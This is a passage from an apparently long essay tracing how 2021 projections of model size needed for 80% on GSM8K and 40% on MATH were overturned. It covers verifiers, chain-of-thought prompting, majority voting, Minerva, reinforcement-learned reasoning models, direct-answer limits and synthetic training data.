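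Cobbe and colleagues also found that the verifier could be much smaller than the generator and still work well. A large generator with a small verifier clearly beat a small generator with a large verifier. They took this to suggest that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse clues to tell good solutions from bad ones.

### Why more attempts eventually hurt

With the 6-billion-parameter models, generating more than 100 solutions per problem kept raising the score up to about 400 solutions, after which it began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search is more likely to turn up a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly rates as correct.

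Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain this pattern mathematically. Best-of-N sampling returns a correct solution only if the highest-scoring correct attempt beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. With few attempts, the outcome depends mostly on average scores, and a decent verifier gives correct solutions a higher average. As the number of attempts grows, the outcome comes to depend on the extremes, so if the scores of incorrect solutions are more spread out, the best-scoring incorrect solution will eventually overtake the best-scoring correct one.

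When both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, Yano and colleagues estimate the number of attempts at which this happens as:

n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

Here μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and incorrect solutions, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. The formula applies when correct solutions have a higher average score and incorrect solutions have a wider spread. It gives roughly the point where the highest incorrect score overtakes the highest correct score, which may not be exactly where accuracy peaks.

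If the gap between the averages is 3.5 times the gap between the standard deviations, n* is about 460, close to the peak in the 2021 experiment. At a ratio of 3, n* is 90, and at 4 it is nearly 3,000. A modest change in the verifier can therefore move the turning point a long way, and a forecaster with scores for up to 400 attempts would have little warning of the decline.

Letting several solutions vote makes the method less dependent on one misleading score. With 100 attempts, Cobbe and colleagues got the best results when the three to five highest-ranked solutions voted on the final answer. With 3,200 attempts, letting about the top 30 vote worked best.

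### The same method on a better-trained model

Verifiers account for part of the gap between the projection and what happened. The rest shows up when the same training problems meet a different base model. Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned Chinchilla, which had trained on much more text for its size than GPT-3, and then added a verifier of Cobbe and colleagues' type:

| Base model | Fine-tuned, one answer | Fine-tuned, with verifier |
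|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 33–35% | 55% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 58.9% | 85.2% |

The two verifier results are not quite comparable, because Uesato and colleagues chose each answer by a vote among the 96 attempts, weighted by the verifier's scores. They report that this was only about one point better than taking the top-ranked solution. So by November 2022 the 2021 method had passed 80% with less than half of GPT-3's parameters.

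The single-answer column is a bigger problem for the projection. On the GPT-3 line, a 70-billion-parameter model should score about 30%, but Chinchilla scored almost twice that. The line was wrong even within the range of sizes that Cobbe and colleagues had measured, because parameter count was the only property of the base model it took into account.

Yuan and colleagues' results support the same point with more models. After fine-tuning on the GSM8K training set, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 35.9% with one answer per problem, about the same as a GPT-3 model 25 times its size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which used twice as much pretraining compute, scored 41.6%. Across the models they compared, pretraining loss predicted the score better than the number of parameters did. They caution that this comparison is only suggestive, because the losses came from different texts that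 were split into tokens in different ways.

Their scores can also be used to repeat the 2021 projection. The Llama 2 models had all trained on about 2 trillion tokens, judging by their compute, and scored 41.6% at 7 billion parameters, 50.0% at 13 billion and 63.2% at 70 billion. A straight line through the scores of the smallest and largest models reaches 80% at about 420 billion parameters, and a logistic curve reaches it at about 640 billion. Less than two years after the original estimate, the same kind of calculation on the same benchmark gave an answer more than 10,000 times smaller. The models still gave one answer per problem, with no verifier.

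By then the question was already out of date, because in June 2022, eight months after the projection, Li and colleagues had raised the best published GSM8K score from 74.4% to 83.2%. They combined a verifier with step-by-step prompts and weighted voting, using code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model whose size they did not know. The verifier helped but was not essential, since an unweighted vote among the same kind of samples reached 80.0%. The verifier without voting reached only 65.9%.

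A model of the smallest size used in the 2021 experiment has since passed 80%. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored between 83% and 85% on 500 GSM8K test problems, with one answer per problem.

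## Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting on GSM8K

At the end of 2021, results from larger models seemed to support pessimism about mathematics. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, with five smaller models trained on the same number of tokens from the same dataset. Gopher improved on the best of the smaller models by more than 25% on 79 of 152 tasks. The gains in mathematics and logic were much smaller, and Gopher did worse than a smaller model on a set of high-school mathematics questions. Rae and colleagues wrote that for certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning "it is unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs", and suggested that the weak results might point to a limitation of large language models in general.

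GSM8K was not among the 152 tasks. Apart from tests of plain text prediction, all of them were multiple choice, and Rae and colleagues counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Gopher therefore had to answer without writing out any working, as did the models on which the MATH projection was based.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A standard few-shot prompt pairs each example question with its answer. In *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues added a short worked solution before each answer and called the method chain-of-thought prompting. A language model tends to continue the pattern of its input, so it then writes out working for the new question too.

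In one example, the prompt includes a solved problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first explains that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. Each prompt ends with a new question, about how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6 more. The model answered 27 after the standard prompt. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

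Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used them for nearly all their sets of word problems. They did not change the models' parameters, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on 7,500 solutions.

The first results were modest. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, scored 6.3% on GSM8K with standard prompting and 14.8% with chain-of-thought prompting, which rose to 19.5% with a calculator. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the full training set, also with a calculator, it scored 31.0%. The straight line behind the 10^16 projection gives between 32% and 34% at that size, so LaMDA was a little below it even after fine-tuning. In January 2022, chain-of-thought prompting needed only eight worked examples instead of a full training set, but it was much less accurate than fine-tuning. It did compare well with fine-tuning when the training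 set contained only easy problems. The eight examples were no harder than the 2,261 training problems that need at most two operations, and LaMDA scored only 14.0% after fine-tuning on those.

### Which part of the working helped

Worked examples lead the model to write an equation, give it more tokens in which to compute, and may help it use relevant knowledge. In the final version of their paper, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested each of these possibilities on LaMDA, which scored 6.5% with standard prompting and 14.3% with full worked examples.

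LaMDA scored 5.4% when the examples contained only an equation before the answer, 6.4% when they instead contained one dot for each character in the equation, and 6.1% when the working came after the answer. None of these did better than standard prompting. The result with dots suggests that extra tokens aren't enough without useful content, though the model had not been trained to use dots for computation. The last result suggests that the model relied on its working to reach the answer.

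Wei and colleagues concluded from the equation test that GSM8K questions are too complicated for a model to translate directly into an equation. The January version of their paper supports this only in part, because a calculator raised the equation-only score from 5.7% to 15.2%, fairly close to the 19.5% for full working with a calculator. LaMDA could evaluate 83% of equations with one operation, but only 36% of those with two and 9.5% of those with three. Much of the benefit of written steps therefore came from splitting the arithmetic into single operations, and explaining the problem in words added about four points.

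The wording of the examples mattered less than whether the prompt included them. LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with solutions that two other members of the group wrote for the same questions, and 11.1% with a deliberately terse version. With examples from the GSM8K training set, whose writers had no background in machine learning, it scored between 12.6% and 12.7%.

### A steeper curve

The dramatic results came when Wei and colleagues applied the same prompt to newer and larger models, including PaLM, a Google family with up to 540 billion parameters:

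| Model | Parameters | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 | 0.35 billion | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
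| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |

The GPT-3 models are later versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and their sizes are presumed. The largest, text-davinci-002, also belongs to a newer generation than the other three, so its jump in accuracy is not due to size alone. PaLM and LaMDA allow a cleaner comparison between model sizes.

In every family the prompt lowered the scores of the smallest models and raised those of the largest. A method with this pattern changes the slope of the curve as well as its height. If the score with standard prompting follows a + b log10(N), the score with the new method can be written as:

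score = (a + c) + (b + d) log10(N)

If d is zero, the method adds c points at every size, and the new line runs parallel to the old one. If d is positive, the gain grows with model size. Chain-of-thought prompting changed PaLM's score by −0.8 points at 8 billion parameters, +20.3 at 62 billion and +39.0 at 540 billion. It raised the average slope between the smallest and largest models from about 7 points per tenfold increase in size to about 29.

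The change in slope has a large effect on any projection. A straight line through the smallest and largest PaLM models with standard prompting reaches 80% at about 10^20.5 parameters. Adding 39 points at every size would lower that to about 10^15, and including the steeper slope as well would lower it to about 10^12.5, or 3.4 trillion.

A forecaster with results only from small models could not have predicted that the method would succeed in larger ones. LaMDA models with 0.4, 2 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.4%, 1.9% and 1.6% with worked examples, all below their scores with standard prompting. These results would have suggested that writing out steps lowers accuracy, as it had for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on MATH. Wei and colleagues also noted that small models' results alone can't predict the method's success in larger ones, because it hurts most models below 10 billion parameters.

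Extrapolation was more accurate once chain-of-thought prompting had begun to work. A straight line through the chain-of-thought scores of the two smaller PaLM models gives about 57% at 540 billion parameters, almost exactly the real score. Some of that accuracy is luck, because the same calculation for LaMDA, from 8 and 68 billion parameters to 137 billion, gives about 10% when the real score was 14.3%.

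The mistakes help explain why size mattered. Small models often wrote fluent but illogical solutions, failed at simple arithmetic, or never reached a final answer. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found 20 misunderstandings of the question, 18 missing steps and 7 other errors. The 540-billion-parameter model corrected a substantial share of each kind. When asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy could cut from 4 feet of wire, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8.

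Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong LaMDA solutions and found that 46% were nearly correct, needing only a small fix such as a corrected calculation or one added step. These solutions still count as failures in the solve rate.

### Step-by-step answers without examples

Worked examples turned out not to be essential. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" instead. After the model had written its reasoning, they gave it the question and reasoning again, with a prompt for the final number.

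Adding this short phrase to the prompt raised text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and the largest PaLM from 12.5% to 43.0%. Eight examples with answers but no working raised text-davinci-002 to only 15.6%, while eight worked examples raised it to 48.7%.

Kojima and colleagues also tried other phrases with text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. The original phrase gave 78.7%, and "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, close to the 17.7% with no phrase. Six phrases that invited step-by-step or logical thinking all gave more than 70%, though their scores differed by several points.

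A single sentence can't teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must already have been there after training. Wei and colleagues had similarly described standard prompting as only a lower bound on what a model can do. The narrow claim about scale alone, drawn from the Gopher results, holds up reasonably well, since even the largest PaLM model scored only 17.9% with standard prompting. But the same model more than tripled its score when it wrote out its working, so the suggestion of a more general limitation does not hold up.

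### Majority voting

Chain-of-thought prompting still relied on a single solution to each problem. In March 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed sampling many solutions and taking the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. Unlike Cobbe and colleagues' verifier method, it requires no second model or extra training.

One problem asks how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. PaLM's single most probable solution subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Other samples reached the correct answer, 25, either by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60 or by locating the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

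Suppose the model writes ten solutions. Four give the correct answer, 25; two give 40, two give 45, one gives 35 and one gives 5. The vote returns 25, even though six of the solutions are wrong. Voting works here because different correct methods lead to the same number, while mistakes lead to different ones.

Majority voting works only if the correct answer comes up more often than any single wrong answer, but the correct answer doesn't need more than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose errors vary. If no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, 40 samples will contain about 12 correct answers and at most about 4 of the most common wrong one. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, it will get about 16 votes, and taking more samples will make it more likely to win.

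With 40 samples for each problem and the same eight worked examples, Wang and colleagues got these results on GSM8K:

| Model | One answer | Vote among 40 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 |

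The two "code-davinci" models are later members of OpenAI's Codex series. Each row uses the same model and examples throughout, so the gain comes from sampling and voting. Voting also helped the stronger models most, because a model that almost never solves a problem produces few correct answers to vote for. This difference would make a curve through these scores steeper still.

Voting helps little unless the samples differ in their reasoning. When Wang and colleagues instead put the examples in 40 different orders and took LaMDA's single most probable solution each time, a vote among the results scored only 19.2%. Weighting the votes by the probability PaLM assigned to each solution, adjusted for length, left its score almost unchanged at 74.1%, so these probabilities were little use for choosing between solutions. Agreement between the samples was more informative, since PaLM was more likely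 to be right on problems where more of them agreed.

Most of the benefit of majority voting comes from the first samples. Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40. Generating 40 solutions with the largest PaLM takes roughly 120 times as many operations as generating one solution of similar length with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That is still a small fraction of what a model with 10^16 parameters would need for a single solution.

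### Passing 80%

Li and colleagues' DiVeRSe, which combined a verifier with weighted voting, was the first system to pass 80%, scoring 83.2% in June 2022. It sampled 20 solutions from each of five different prompts per problem, so that a poor choice of examples would affect only some of the 100 attempts.

Using five prompts instead of one raised code-davinci-002's score in an ordinary vote from 76.7% to 80.0%. With a hundred prompts and one solution from each, the score fell to 73.0%. The verifier could also correct mistakes made by the ordinary vote. In one problem, Mark pays $5,400 for packs of cards that turn out to be worth $6,500. The ordinary vote gave his profit as $6,500, while the vote weighted by the verifier gave the correct answer, $1,100.

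The size of the winning model is uncertain, but Wang and colleagues described code-davinci-002 as a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, which would make it about 57,000 times smaller than the projected model. Even if it were a hundred times larger than that, it would still be more than 500 times smaller than the projected model.

The projection of 10^16 parameters was for a model that gives one answer to each problem, but DiVeRSe used 100 attempts. With one answer, code-davinci-002's best score in Wei and colleagues' experiments was 63.1%, or 65.4% with a calculator. By June 2022, these methods had therefore beaten the target score, but not yet under the projection's original conditions.

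### The prompt and the model behind it

Changing only the prompt, from standard to chain-of-thought, raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 17.9% to 56.9%. That gain doesn't show that better prompts overturned the 2021 projection, because Cobbe and colleagues' fine-tuned models already wrote out their steps. The standard-prompting score is therefore the wrong baseline, and the gain over it can't simply be subtracted from the projection's error.

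LaMDA allows the relevant comparison, between prompting and fine-tuning on the same model. It scored 19.5% with prompting and 31.0% with fine-tuning. PaLM's 56.9% with prompting is well above the 37% to 40% that the 2021 line gives at 540 billion parameters, but these papers include no version of PaLM fine-tuned on GSM8K, so it's impossible to say how far above the line fine-tuning would have put it. Chinchilla's 58.9% after ordinary fine-tuning suggests that a better base model could produce a gap of that size without any new prompt.

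Li and colleagues ran the most useful test, applying the same methods to three OpenAI models. One was davinci, the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters:

| Model | Worked examples, one answer | Vote among 100 | DiVeRSe |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 8.7% | 18.9% | 30.9% |
| text-davinci-002 | 37.1% | 58.2% | 70.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | 55.3% | 76.7% | 82.3% |

Each row of the table shows one model and each column shows one method. With worked examples, 100 attempts per problem and a verifier, the original GPT-3 scored only 30.9%. In 2021, a fine-tuned model of the same size had scored about 33% with one answer per problem, and 55% with a verifier. The new methods were therefore no improvement for the kind of model on which Cobbe and colleagues based their projection.

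The score rises 73.6 points from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Changing the model accounts for 47 to 51 of those points and changing the method for 22 to 27, depending on which change comes first. All three models wrote out their steps in every column, so this split doesn't measure how much writing out the steps helps.

Chain-of-thought prompting revealed how much better the newer models were. Wei and colleagues found that, with standard prompting, text-davinci-002 scored 15.6% and code-davinci-002 scored 19.7%, both far below the fine-tuned GPT-3 of 2021. When the examples in the prompt included worked solutions, code-davinci-002 scored 43 points higher. The new training and the new prompt improved results far more together than either did alone, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them.

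The exact split is also less certain than it looks in the table. Three groups tested code-davinci-002 with worked examples and one answer per problem, and got 55.3%, 60.1% and 63.1%. Li and colleagues drew their examples from the GSM8K training set, while the other two groups used the eight handwritten ones. These differences are too small to change the conclusion about the original GPT-3, but larger than the gains from some published methods.

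The reason the newer models were better is less clear. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% and the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA only 8.2% with the same prompt. Training on code may have helped code-davinci-002, and training to follow instructions may have helped text-davinci-002. But code-davinci-001 had also been trained on code, and it scored 14.6% in Wang and colleagues' test, compared with 60.1% for code-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues noted that little was publicly known about how the training data differed between versions. An outside forecaster in 2022 could therefore see a 45-point improvement with the same prompt, but not which changes in training had caused it.

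## MATH scores after the projection: Minerva, later models, and models denied written steps

On MATH, the gains from better training and better prompting are easier to separate, because one group tested the same models before and after further training. In June 2022, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues introduced Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They further trained the three PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on mathematical text.

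The new text came to 38.5 billion tokens, 17.5 billion from web pages and 21 billion from research papers. Cleaning a web page for training can easily destroy its formulas, so the group built a process that removed most of the page's code but kept the mathematical notation. They also mixed in 5% general text.

The same four problems, with full solutions, preceded every new question in the test. In one, Terrell lifts two 20-pound weights 12 times, and the solution calculates that he must lift two 15-pound weights 16 times to lift the same total weight. The models could write up to 512 tokens per answer, whereas GPT-3 was limited to 20 in the 2021 test.

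| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The two smaller models voted among 256 solutions to each problem and the largest among 64.

The largest Minerva model passed 40% with nearly 2 × 10^23 times fewer parameters than the projected 10^35. The 62-billion-parameter model, about a third the size of GPT-3, passed it too. Both needed majority voting, because no Minerva model reached 40% with a single answer.

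### Dividing up the gain

The best published score before Minerva was still 6.9%, from the largest GPT-2 model, so Minerva raised the record by 43.4 points. Of that gain, 1.9 points came from moving from GPT-2 to the largest PaLM model, 24.8 from training on mathematical text and 16.7 from voting.

The first of these figures reflects several changes. PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and wrote out its steps, which should both have helped. But unlike GPT-2, it had not been trained on AMPS or fine-tuned on MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 1.5% to 5.6%, so it might have raised the largest PaLM's score by several points too. They did not test any of the models without written steps, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from writing them.

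Written steps probably account for part of the other two gains, so we also can't conclude that they were worth less than 1.9 points. Mathematical text makes each step more reliable, which helps most when a model writes its steps down, and voting works because the written solutions differ.

PaLM, a general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8%, close to the roughly 10% that the 2021 straight-line projection gives for a model of that size. The agreement is partly luck, because the test conditions were so different. PaLM's score nearly quadrupled after it was trained on more mathematics.

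Increasing model size raised scores much more after that training. Between the smallest and largest models, PaLM gained about 4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and Minerva about 11, compared with 1.28 for GPT-2. Extending a straight line through each pair of scores, still with one answer per problem, PaLM would reach 40% at about 10^19.4 parameters and Minerva at about 10^12.3, or 2 trillion. The Minerva slope may understate the effect of size, because the largest model trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new mixture and the smallest on 164 billion.

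The benefit of the mathematical text can also be expressed as an equivalent increase in model size, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for AMPS. The smallest Minerva model scored 14.1%, well above the largest PaLM. On PaLM's straight line, a model would need about 11 trillion parameters to match that score, more than 1,200 times as many as the smallest Minerva had. On a logistic curve, it would need about 200 times as many. Both factors exceed the 130-fold benefit that Hendrycks and colleagues claimed for AMPS.

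The same text helped far less on GSM8K, where it raised the largest model's single-answer score only from 56.5% to 58.8%. General web text probably contains enough everyday arithmetic for grade-school problems, but not enough algebra and number theory for competition problems. A size-equivalent factor measured on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the factor on another, even when both are made up of maths problems.

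OpenAI's davinci-002 also scored above the 2021 line. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave it the same test as Minerva when it was OpenAI's latest public model, and it scored 19.1% with one answer per problem. If it had 175 billion parameters, as other researchers presumed, its projected score was 9.5%.

### Whether Minerva really solved the problems

To estimate how often Minerva reached a correct answer through bad reasoning, Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems, 20 from each difficulty level. About 8% of the correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, and at the hardest level 30% did. If the overall rate also applied to the largest model's voted answers, excluding such answers would lower its score to about 46%.

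Minerva's developers also looked for signs of memorisation. They took the 100 problems that the model solved most consistently, searched the web part of the training data for similar text and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the problems. They then changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems the model had solved, and found no clear drop in accuracy. Each check covered few problems, but together they make it unlikely that memorisation explains a gain of more than 40 points.

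The 62-billion-parameter model's results over repeated attempts were a better sign of later progress. For 84.5% of the test problems, at least one of its 256 solutions ended in the right answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the figure would still be above 68% after excluding solutions that were right only by accident. The model could therefore produce a correct solution to most of the problems, but it solved only 27.6% of the test problems with a single attempt.

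### The rest of the climb

The record MATH score reached 69.6% by June 2023, a year after Minerva. According to HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, leading models scored above 90% in 2024.

Many later results use MATH-500, which contains 500 of the 5,000 test problems. In January 2026, Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) listed Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4%, Grok 4 at 96.2% and GPT-5 at 96.0%, a difference of one problem between each model and the next. Vals AI has stopped testing new models because the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

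Researchers had already moved on to harder competitions. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 78% on the 15 harder problems from HMMT, an American high-school tournament. It solved all but one of them at least once.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Much of the later progress came from reasoning models, which write out many steps of working before they answer. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it solutions to copy.

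Mathematics suits this method because a program can check a final answer. In a common version, called GRPO, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. A model that finds the right solution once in many tries, as Minerva often did, can learn this way to find it on the first attempt.

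The method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tried it on a small model that already solved every problem in its training task. All its attempts earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from and didn't change. The same thing happens when every attempt fails, which is one reason reinforcement learning works better on a model that is already fairly good at mathematics.

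This kind of training doesn't require people to write out solutions, and the model can use as many steps as help it. It can check its results and try another approach when it detects an error, so one wrong step need not make the final answer wrong.

Higher scores during reinforcement learning don't always mean that a model has learned new mathematics. He et al. trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score was 61.5% after 30 training steps, 69.5% after 150 and 64.4% after 300. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the temporary gain must have come from something else, perhaps a change in how the model used what it already knew. Even with correct rewards, a version of the model that had already been through post-training fell from 85.3% to 78.2% between steps 45 and 255.

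With long reasoning, very small models can now pass the 40% mark. He et al. tested four reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, and all scored at least 65%. The smallest has as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that scored 6.9% in 2021, almost 26 orders of magnitude fewer than the projection required.

That small model could write more than 8,000 tokens before answering, and its developer, DeepSeek, had trained it on solutions from a much larger reasoning model. Its parameter count reflects the resources needed to run it, but not most of those used to create it.

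### Making recent models answer at once

Minerva and the reasoning models wrote out their steps, so the 2021 line could still have been right about immediate answers.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected the data to check this in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They gave 14 models the MATH problems twice, once with an instruction to answer immediately and once with an instruction to reason step by step. In the first condition the answers began about 30 characters into the output on average, which leaves no room for working. The table compares some of their results with the 2021 line:

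| Model | Parameters | 2021 line | Immediate answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 7.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 7.8% | 13.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 9.0% | 22.8% | 64.4% |
| Qwen 2 | 7 billion | 7.8% | 13.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen 2 | 72 billion | 9.0% | 23.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | not published | – | 35.2% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not published | – | 39.4% | 62.1% |

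Written steps account for more than half of each model's score in the table, except for Llama 2, which gained almost nothing from them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gained about 23 points, or just over a third of its score. Sprague and colleagues found that the steps help mainly with carrying out calculations and less with planning a solution.

But models also got much better at answering without written steps. Llama 3.1 scored more than three times as high as Llama 2 at nearly the same size. At the 2021 slope, that 9.8-point gain would have taken more than seven tenfold increases in parameters. Gemini 1.5 Pro came within a point of the 40% target without writing any steps.

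Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 also improved faster with size, gaining about 10 points for each tenfold increase, roughly eight times as much as GPT-2. Straight lines through their immediate-answer scores reach 40% at about 4 trillion parameters for Llama 3.1 and 3 trillion for Qwen 2, and logistic curves reach it at about 1 trillion for both. So the projected size was too large by more than 22 orders of magnitude, even for models denied written steps. The projection was based on how direct answers improved with size in one series of small models, and series with better training scored higher and improved faster as they grew.

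Scores on GSM8K improved similarly. In 2021, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 5.2% when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to give only the final answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 later scored 18.5% in a test by Sprague and colleagues.

The main doubt about the MATH scores is contamination, which means that models may have trained on the test problems. The problems and their solutions have been public since 2021, and memorised answers help most when a model can't write out its steps. The effect is plain in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Without written steps, it scores 80% to 90% on MATH and other well-known competition sets, and it does about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, whereas a model that was really solving them should do worse as they get harder.

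On a set of 907 less familiar competition problems, most of them easy, the same model scores 45% when it answers immediately and about 91% when it can reason first. Its accuracy with immediate answers falls steadily as the problems get harder. The 45% can't be compared with the 2021 curve, because the set is easier than much of MATH. But it is good evidence that recent models can do real mathematics without writing anything down, and that memorisation doesn't fully explain the rise in direct scores.

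Meaningless extra text also helps a little. Opus 4.5's score on those problems rises to 51% when the prompt includes filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, before the answer. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that dots in place of working did not help LaMDA, so this is another technique whose failure in an older model poorly predicted its effect on later ones.

### How far direct answers could go

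A model computes each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. Filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can compute in sequence. Written steps do, because the model takes each one as new input and passes it through all the layers again.

He and colleagues measured the limit with an artificial task, in which a model must combine a list of moves, each drawn from the same set of 60, into one overall move. Small models trained to write down each intermediate result solved lists of up to 128 moves perfectly. With filler in place of those results, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Models trained without written steps could track about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

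Larger language models usually have more layers, so they can do longer calculations in a single pass. Minerva had 32 layers at 8 billion parameters and 118 at 540 billion. But a model with any fixed number of layers can't complete a long enough chain of dependent steps in one pass.

On MATH-500, He and colleagues let the four reasoning models write their working, then replaced it with filler and made them answer immediately. The models scored between 13% and 33%, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored highest. The 2021 projection gives less than 9% for a model of that size. Larger models solved more problems without their working, but erasing it lowered scores by 52 to 60 percentage points at every size.

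Direct answers may therefore stop improving at some score below 100%. Nobody knows what that score would be for MATH, whose problems differ widely in how many dependent steps they need. A forecaster who fitted a new curve to the direct scores from 2024 would have much better data than Hendrycks and colleagues had, but could not see such a limit before models reached it.

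## Small models that passed 80 percent on GSM8K, and whether the scores are real

Cobbe and colleagues judged in 2021 that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 would probably need at least 100 times as much training data, or about 750,000 problems, to score 80% on GSM8K. The largest public collection they knew of, Ape210K, held only 210,000 elementary-school problems, in Chinese and without solutions in words. Two years later, researchers could use a large language model to write the problems, and they trained much smaller models on the results. Training examples written by a model are called synthetic data.

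### Twelve million problems from GPT-3.5

Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) produced most of the 12.3 million problems in *TinyGSM* by giving GPT-3.5 a question from the GSM8K training set, without the solution, and asking for ten similar problems that used varied language and took several steps. After each problem, GPT-3.5 wrote a Python program to work out the answer. The researchers sent the same request many times for each question and relied on random sampling for variety.

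In one of the new problems, Sarah buys 10 trays of food at $50 each and 8 cases of drinks at $20 each. The program stores the four numbers, multiplies each quantity by its price and adds the results to get $660. A computer runs the program, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. The calculator played a similar role for GPT-3 in 2021. About a third of the dataset came from questions with an irrelevant detail added, to teach models to ignore such details.

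Liu and colleagues filtered the data lightly, removing problems that were very short or contained no numbers, and programs that would not run. They didn't check the answers, because they had no answer key. They considered keeping only the problems on which repeated GPT-3.5 solutions agreed, but these were mainly easy. An early 350-million-parameter model that scored about 50% on GSM8K already got more than 87% of them right, so training on them would have taught it little.

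Wrong answers in the training data may also do less harm than expected. For *MathScale*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 list the topics and skills in about 20,000 existing questions, then write 2 million new questions from combinations of these that tend to occur together. In a small experiment, they asked GPT-4 to find and replace the wrong solutions, but models trained on the corrected data did no better. They tentatively suggest that the smaller model learns to imitate GPT-3.5, and that even faulty solutions help it do so.

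### A 1.3-billion-parameter model and its verifier

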